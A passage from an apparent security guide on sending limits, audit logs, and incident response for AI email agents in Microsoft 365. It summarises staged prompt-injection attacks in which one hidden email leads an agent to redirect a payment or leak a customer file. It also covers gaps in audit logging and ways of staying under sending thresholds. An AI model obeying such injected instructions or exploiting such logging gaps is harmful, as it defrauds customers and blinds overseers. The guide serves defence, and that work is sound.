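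People can also work within limits this low. CPCC's *Exchange Online Anti-Spam Sending Limits* describes a college that limits most students to 25 external recipients an hour and 100 total recipients a day, and provisional students to 50 total recipients a day.

The administrator also has to check the order of the policies, because Exchange applies only the first one that matches a sender. If the assistant's mailbox also belongs to a group whose policy has a higher priority and a looser limit, the limit of 100 has no effect.

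An outbound spam policy is less suited to agents with delegated access or application permissions, because it applies to mailboxes rather than the applications that use them. An agent with delegated access shares an employee's mailbox, so the limit has to leave room for the employee's own mail, and an agent that sends too much can block the employee from sending. An agent with an application permission can send from many mailboxes, each with its own limit. If each of 100 mailboxes may write to 100 people a day, the agent can reach 10,000.

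The company can instead count messages in the agent's software. A counter in the sending tool can apply to one agent across all the mailboxes it uses, and can stop that agent without affecting anyone else. A thief with the agent's token would bypass the counter, so the company still needs a limit in Exchange.

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, describes an assistant that a malicious email tricks into searching the inbox and forwarding sensitive information. The guide lists read-only access and requiring a person to press Send among the ways to avoid the attack. It mentions a rate limit on sending only as a way to reduce the damage.

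### Automatic blocking

An attacker can't count on reaching the published limits. According to Microsoft's *Outbound spam protection in EOP*, the service scans every outgoing message for spam. It sends suspicious messages through a separate group of servers with a poorer reputation, to protect the main servers' reputation with receiving providers. Microsoft blocks accounts that keep sending spam.

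Microsoft also blocks accounts that send too much too quickly, even if the filter finds nothing wrong with the messages. It sets separate thresholds for individual users and for whole tenants. These limits matter for an abused agent because it may write new text for each recipient, leaving no repeated message for the filter to recognise.

Microsoft keeps its thresholds for automatic blocking secret so that spammers can't stay just below them. It says they are high enough that an average business user never reaches them and low enough to help contain the damage from a spammer. Nobody outside Microsoft can check whether they are low enough, because it publishes no figures for how many messages a compromised account typically sends before being blocked. A business therefore can't treat automatic blocking as a substitute for its own sending limit.

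### Why a few well-aimed messages get through

A limit changes an attack only if the attacker wants to send more than it allows:

recipients reached = the smaller of the number the attacker wants and the limit

The table applies this to four attacks from one Exchange mailbox on a single day.

| What the attacker wants to send | Service limit of 10,000 | Strict limit of 800 | Agent's limit of 100 |
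|---|---|---|---|
| An advertisement to 50,000 strangers | 10,000 | 800 | 100 |
| Phishing to 600 contacts | 600 | 600 | 100 |
| False bank details to 300 customers | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| One request to change a payment | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hourly limits can stop somewhat more spam than the table suggests. If the 600 contacts were all outside the company and the agent wrote to them within an hour, Microsoft's strict setting would block it after the first 400. But an attacker who spread the messages over two hours would reach all 600.

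Sending limits restrict bulk spam most. The criminals behind August's fake-invoice campaign sent more than a million emails in three days from accounts at email delivery services, which exist to send mail in bulk. To send that many from hijacked Exchange mailboxes, they would have had to use up the allowances of at least 16 companies the size of the manufacturer on all three days.

Sending limits do little to prevent fraud, because one message can be enough. In Barracuda's staged test, one email to the finance team redirected the payment, and in Varonis's, one reply gave away the customer file. An agent limited to 20 messages a day could still make 20 such attempts. Lowering the limit further would soon stop the agent from doing its job, and the first fraudulent message would still go out.

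Targeted mail also attracts less suspicion. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines*, a message is less likely to be marked as spam if the recipient has saved the sender as a contact. A supplier who has written to the clerk for years may well have saved the clerk's address. Against this kind of attack, a company has to rely on narrower access and checks such as recipient allowlists.

A sending limit on each agent also doesn't cap how much mail one person gets from all of them. Each of the iLands agents that wrote to Jeff Sebo could have done so within a modest limit, so a company with several agents would need both limits and a shared record of whom the agents have contacted.

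### Complaints and the company's reputation

Email providers count spam reports against the sender's domain. Google warns that these reports can lower a domain's reputation over time and make its future messages more likely to go to spam. A sudden rise in volume can have a similar effect, or lead Google to slow delivery. Because the clerk's real invoices come from the same domain as the agent's spam, they can end up in spam folders even after the agent has stopped.

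Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* tells senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1 percent and never let it reach 0.3 percent. Yahoo also asks all senders to stay below 0.3 percent and may delay mail from domains with high complaint rates. Google's rules cover mail to personal Gmail accounts, not mail to companies that use Google Workspace.

A small company can reach these thresholds with only a few complaints. Suppose the manufacturer sends 400 messages a day to Gmail users and a hijacked agent adds 600. Three complaints among these 1,000 messages would bring the rate to 0.3 percent. Google calculates the rate daily and says the effect on delivery is graduated, so one bad day probably does less harm than a week of them. The company therefore has a good reason to stop an agent quickly, even if its messages are only a nuisance.

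Google permanently classes a domain as a bulk sender once it has sent close to 5,000 messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. An Exchange mailbox sending individual messages at 30 a minute could reach that number in under three hours. From then on, the company would have to meet Google's stricter requirements, which include setting up SPF, DKIM and DMARC and offering one-click unsubscribe in marketing mail. If a bulk sender's complaint rate exceeds 0.3 percent, Google won't help it with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row.

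Microsoft advises companies to send bulk mail from a separate subdomain, such as m.contoso.com, to protect the delivery of their ordinary mail. The manufacturer could do the same for an agent that has its own mailbox and writes to people the firm doesn't know. This would only partly separate the agent's mail, because Google counts messages from a subdomain and its main domain together toward the 5,000-message threshold. An agent that works in the clerk's mailbox can't be separated this way, because its mail and the clerk's come from the same address.

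## Audit logs and the response to an abused agent

A fraudulent message that gets past a company's checks and sending limits still leaves records. The company needs these records to find out which agent sent the message, whose access it used, who else received one, and whether the attacker can send more. They are spread over several logs, some of which are off by default or deleted within weeks.

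### An invoice sent in an employee's name

Graeber, writing for the security company Red Canary, staged a case in a test tenant on 8 May 2026 and investigated it using Microsoft's logs. In the staged case, an agent emailed another company's finance chief under an employee's name, with the subject line "Here is your invoice".

The investigation began with the mailbox log, which administrators search through Purview, Microsoft's compliance service. The log recorded the agent's ID number, the employee's address, the recipient, the subject, the time (15:27:05 UTC) and the message's size, but not its text.

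The Microsoft Graph log showed that software had sent the message by calling Graph's send-mail operation. It recorded the network address the call came from and the program that made it, which identified itself as PowerShell, a scripting tool.

The sign-in log showed the agent's name, Agent001. Twenty seconds before the email went out, the agent had received a token that let it act as the employee. The token's scopes included Mail.Send, Mail.ReadWrite and MailboxSettings.ReadWrite. The last of these lets software create inbox rules, so whoever held the token could also have hidden the recipient's replies.

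A separate audit record shows the employee had consented to the agent's blueprint at 15:06:23, less than 21 minutes before the email. Graeber describes this as one user's consent, but the record lists the grant's type as "AllPrincipals", Microsoft's label for a grant that covers every user in the tenant. An investigator who missed that label might assume only one employee was exposed.

### The identifiers that join the records

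Graeber could match the three main records exactly because they share identifiers, though the logs don't always use the same names for them.

| Identifier | What it marks | Mailbox log | Graph log | Sign-in log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request ID | One call to Graph | ClientRequestId | ClientRequestId | None |
| Token ID | One token | UniqueTokenId | SignInActivityId | UniqueTokenIdentifier |
| Session ID | Everything issued from one login | SessionId | SessionId | SessionId |

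An investigator can use the request ID to trace an email to the call that sent it, and the token ID to find anything else the agent did with the same token. According to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID Boosts Identity Security with Linkable Token Identifiers*, the session ID links all the tokens and cookies issued during a single login, so it can reveal further tokens. Microsoft also includes these identifiers in its Teams and SharePoint logs, where an investigator can check whether the agent posted messages or opened files.

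Microsoft tells investigators to start from the user's sign-in and search the other logs by hand. The Graph log has its own field, UniqueTokenId, but it was empty in the invoice case. Timestamps can also mislead. In all three agent cases that Graeber published, the token's recorded issue time was five minutes earlier than the sign-in that produced it. In the invoice case, the sign-in record's general timestamp was also almost two minutes later than the email, so sorting the logs by that field would put the email before the sign-in. In September, Microsoft (2026) listed a single timeline with both the session and token IDs as still in development.

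Matching records is less reliable when the logs share no identifier for the event. In another of Graeber's cases, Agent001 added a secret to a blueprint. The audit record of that change had no network address and labelled the agent "notAgentic", so Graeber had to match it to a Graph call by the agent's ID and the approximate time. The two records were 59 seconds apart. As published, they also list different blueprints, which may be an editing error but could also mean the match is wrong.

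### Where the mailbox log misleads

The network address in the mailbox log belonged to Microsoft, not to the computer that had requested the email. Only the Graph and sign-in logs included that computer's address. A company that relied on the mailbox log could block the wrong address or mistake the email for routine activity by Microsoft's own systems. Graeber found the same problem in the Teams log when an agent with its own account posted a suspicious link.

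The raw mailbox record also shows that the caller had chosen not to save the email in Sent Items, a detail Graeber doesn't comment on, so the employee would have found no copy there. The logs don't contain the text either, so the company would have had to get the message from the recipient or from a copy kept under its own mail policies.

Graeber inferred that the agent was acting for a person from two values in the sign-in record, because no field in the logs records this directly. One value showed that an agent had signed in, and the other, "notAgentic", showed that the account it was acting for belonged to a person. If the agent had been using its own account, the second value would have been "agentIDuser". Sign-ins by an agent acting alone appear in a different table. Graeber learned to tell these cases apart by generating each kind of sign-in and comparing the results, which a company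 can do before it has an incident.

Even when this inference is right, it shows only that the agent held a token for the employee's account. The employee may never have asked for the email.

### Why the agent sent the message

The logs would look much the same whether the employee requested the invoice, a hidden instruction triggered it, or a thief used the agent's credentials. There is no sign that an AI model took part in this case. Any software with the right credentials can use the "Agent001" identity, and here the software was apparently a script.

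To find out why an agent sent an email, an investigator needs the agent's own record of the prompts it received, the content it read and the tools it called. Suppose the accounts clerk asked for a summary of the morning's mail. If the record shows that the agent opened a stranger's message and then called its sending tool, that message is the likely cause. If the mailbox log lists a sent email but a complete agent record has no matching tool call, someone probably used the agent's token in other software.

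Microsoft's audit logs record which files and emails Copilot accessed, and whether Microsoft detected an injected instruction in any of them. A message with no detection may still contain one, since detectors can fail, as two did in most of Wu and colleagues' trials. The logs identify the prompt and the response but don't include their text. Microsoft stores that text in the user's mailbox, where investigators can find it with eDiscovery, Microsoft's search tool for legal cases.

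Agent 365, Microsoft's platform for managing agents, can collect more, including the details of each tool call and what the tool returned. Agents built in Copilot Studio send these records automatically, but Microsoft lists several exceptions:

- Agent 365 gets no records of sessions in which the user hasn't signed in.
- It gets none from agents that serve several tenants, or from agents whose names are longer than 42 characters.
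- Copilot Studio cuts long tool arguments and responses short, and redacts sensitive data.

An agent that anyone can use without signing in is therefore easy to reach and poorly logged. Truncation could also remove a hidden instruction near the end of a long email.

Companies that build agents elsewhere have to set up logging themselves. Developers decide what custom and third-party agents send to Microsoft's Agent 365. Google Cloud's monitoring tools can display an agent's activity only after developers configure the agent to send that data.

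### How long the records last

The mailbox log usually outlasts the records that could explain the agent's behaviour.

| Microsoft record | How long it lasts | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox activity | 180 days, or one year | Standard auditing, or an E5 licence for the user to get the full year |
| Copilot interactions | 180 days | Standard auditing |
| Use of non-Microsoft AI applications | 180 days | Pay-as-you-go billing |
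| Calls to Graph | As long as the company stores them | Entra ID P1 or P2, and an administrator to turn the log on |
| Sign-ins in Entra | As little as 7 days | Depends on the licence |
| Agent activity in Agent 365 | 30 days | An Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7 licence |

The 30-day limit matters most for payment fraud, which may go unnoticed until someone asks about an overdue invoice. If the manufacturer discovers after 45 days that a customer paid a criminal, it can still see that the clerk's mailbox sent the false bank details, but the record of what the agent read beforehand will be gone unless someone exported it.

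Microsoft offers retention of audit records for up to ten years with an add-on, but changing the licence or policy after an incident doesn't bring back lost records or extend the life of those already stored. A company can also shorten retention by accident, because a custom retention policy overrides the one-year default. Different rules apply to records of software that acts with no user signed in, and *Control 1.7*, a guide to audit logging, puts their retention at a fixed one year.

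Agent 365 stores an agent's data only if at least one user in the tenant has a suitable licence assigned, according to Microsoft's *Agent 365 observability concepts*. If the company has bought licences but assigned none, the service still accepts the data and returns a success code, but stores nothing.

Microsoft also moved threat detection for agents built in Copilot Studio and Foundry, its developer platform, to the Agent 365 licence on 1 July 2026. Companies without the licence lost this detection. Those that already used Agent 365 to block suspicious actions had to recreate their rules, because the old ones stopped blocking that day.

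Google Workspace has similar logs. The Gmail log shows who sent and received a message and whether it arrived, and the OAuth log shows which applications a user has authorised and with which scopes. An investigator can find the recipients in the Gmail log, then check the OAuth log for an application with permission to send. If the application used domain-wide delegation, there may be no user authorisation, so the investigator has to check the administrators' log for the change that granted the delegation. None of these logs records why an agent sent a message.

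### Activity that Microsoft failed to log

An audit log can omit things an agent did. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that the audit log sometimes didn't show that Copilot had opened a file it summarised. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that a user could cause this just by asking Copilot not to link to the file. It could also happen by chance.

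Microsoft rated the fault "important", scheduled a full fix for 17 August and told Korman it didn't plan to notify customers. A researcher at another company had reported the same problem a year earlier. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the fault more narrowly, as details missing from audit records for files stored in SharePoint.

The fault affected records of file access, not of sent mail, and Korman doesn't report that any attacker used it. It still makes older incidents harder to investigate. If an agent emailed a customer list to a stranger in July 2025, the lack of a log entry would not prove that Copilot hadn't opened the list.

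Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in late August and September 2025, Copilot Studio failed to log four kinds of change that a person with editing rights could make to an agent. That person could have removed the agent's sign-in requirement, turned off its conversation log and published the new version without leaving the expected audit records.

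Microsoft fixed the logging by early October, but two of the four kinds of change, those to the sign-in requirement and to the conversation log, soon stopped appearing reliably again. Datadog still saw the problem in March 2026, when Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce it. A company can check for such gaps by making a harmless change to a test agent and looking for the record a day later.

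### Detecting abuse while it is happening

The easiest change to notice is a rise in volume, but an alert needs a sensible idea of what is normal. A common rule raises an alarm when a day's total exceeds the average by three standard deviations:

alarm level = average + 3 × standard deviation

If an agent sends between 35 and 45 messages every day, spread evenly over that range, the alarm level is about 50. Suppose another agent sends 5 messages on most days and 300 statements on the last of the month's 21 working days. Its average is about 19 and its standard deviation about 63, which puts the alarm level at about 207. The statements would set off a false alarm every month. An attacker could also send 200 messages on an ordinary day, 40 times the usual number, without setting off the alarm.

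Email to new recipients is a better sign of abuse when an agent normally writes to the same suppliers. It is not a better sign when the agent handles customer support, which regularly involves writing to new people, or when the fraud targets existing contacts.

Microsoft offers six risk signals for agents in Entra ID Protection, which requires an Entra ID P2 licence:

- The agent accesses a resource it doesn't usually use.
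- It signs in more often than usual.
- It tries to reach something it has no permission for.
- It signs in for a user whose account Microsoft considers risky.
- Its activity matches a known pattern of attack.
- An administrator has confirmed that it is compromised.

None of these signals is based on the number of messages or recipients. An agent hijacked by a hidden instruction can send phishing from its usual mailbox, with its usual token and permissions, without triggering any of the first three. The risky-user signal is more promising for detecting an intruder in an employee's account. All six are "offline" detections, which Microsoft calculates after the activity, so the mail may already have been sent when an alert appears. An administrator's confirmation also comes only after an investigation, so it can't prompt one.

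Microsoft has extended its insider-risk tools to cover agents at companies with Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7. The tools check for behaviour such as leaking data, so they would be better suited to a case like Varonis's customer file than to one where an agent sends an ordinary advertisement.

New consents and the addresses that calls come from are useful signals even if an agent's workload is irregular. A small company gets few enough new consents for an administrator to review each one that includes permission to send mail. In the staged invoice case, that administrator would have had about 20 minutes. If an agent always runs on the same servers, a Graph call from any other address suggests that someone has stolen its token, even if it sends few messages. The company has to get the address from the Graph log, because the mailbox log may show only Microsoft's. Checking addresses doesn't detect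 hidden instructions, since a hijacked agent keeps running on its usual servers.

### Stopping the agent

The company should first disable the agent rather than delete it, because its settings may explain what happened. In Entra, disabling an agent prevents it from signing in again. Marking it as compromised sets its risk level to high, but this blocks the agent only if the company already has a policy against high-risk agents.

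Graeber recommends disabling an agent's user account if the agent sends malicious messages. In his cases, Agent001 used that account for the Teams message but the employee's account for the invoice, so disabling only the agent's own account would have left it able to send mail as the employee.

Existing tokens may keep working after the block. The sign-in record for the invoice shows that its token didn't support continuous access evaluation, a feature that lets Microsoft's services cut off a token before it expires. Such tokens usually last an hour or more. At Exchange's limit of 30 messages a minute, an attacker could send 1,800 separate emails in an hour. The company can keep spam from reaching outsiders with a mail rule that rejects everything the affected mailbox sends them.

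Someone should also export the agent's activity records that day, before the 30-day limit removes any of them.

### Revoking access and replacing credentials

The company next has to revoke the user's sessions, which stops old refresh tokens from working, and remove the agent's consent. The consent record shows whether the grant covers one employee or all of them. After consent phishing, the company also has to remove the malicious application's access.

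Next, the company has to replace the blueprint's known secret and check the audit log for any secrets the attacker added, since those would still work. Each secret has its own ID, and Graeber explains that investigators can search later sign-ins for that ID to see whether anyone used the secret. The company should also replace any passwords or keys in mail that the agent disclosed, such as the cloud keys that Varonis's test agent sent to "Dan".

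### Cleaning the mailbox

Any inbox rules the attacker created will still be working. Before anyone relies on the mailbox again, an administrator should check it for rules that delete, move or forward messages, and for forwarding settings elsewhere in the mailbox.

If a hidden instruction in a message caused the abuse, the company also has to remove that message from the mailbox and from any store of old mail that the agent searches. Otherwise the agent may read the message again after being turned back on. To let users delete messages the agent posted in Teams, an administrator may have to change the messaging policy, which blocks this by default.

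### Finding and warning the recipients

The list of recipients should come from the mailbox log, since the invoice case left nothing in Sent Items. Searching by the agent's ID finds mail it sent for other employees, and searching by session finds mail sent with other tokens from the same login. Each record also includes the internet message ID, which the recipient's administrators can use to find and remove the message.

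Warnings need to go out through a channel the attacker doesn't control. In January's campaign, the attacker controlled the mailbox. A useful warning includes the subject line and time of the false message, along with instructions for the recipient, such as to ignore the new bank details or report having entered a password.

If the message asked for money, one person should phone to warn the customer while another disables the agent, because the customer's bank may still be able to stop the transfer. The caller should use a number the company already had.
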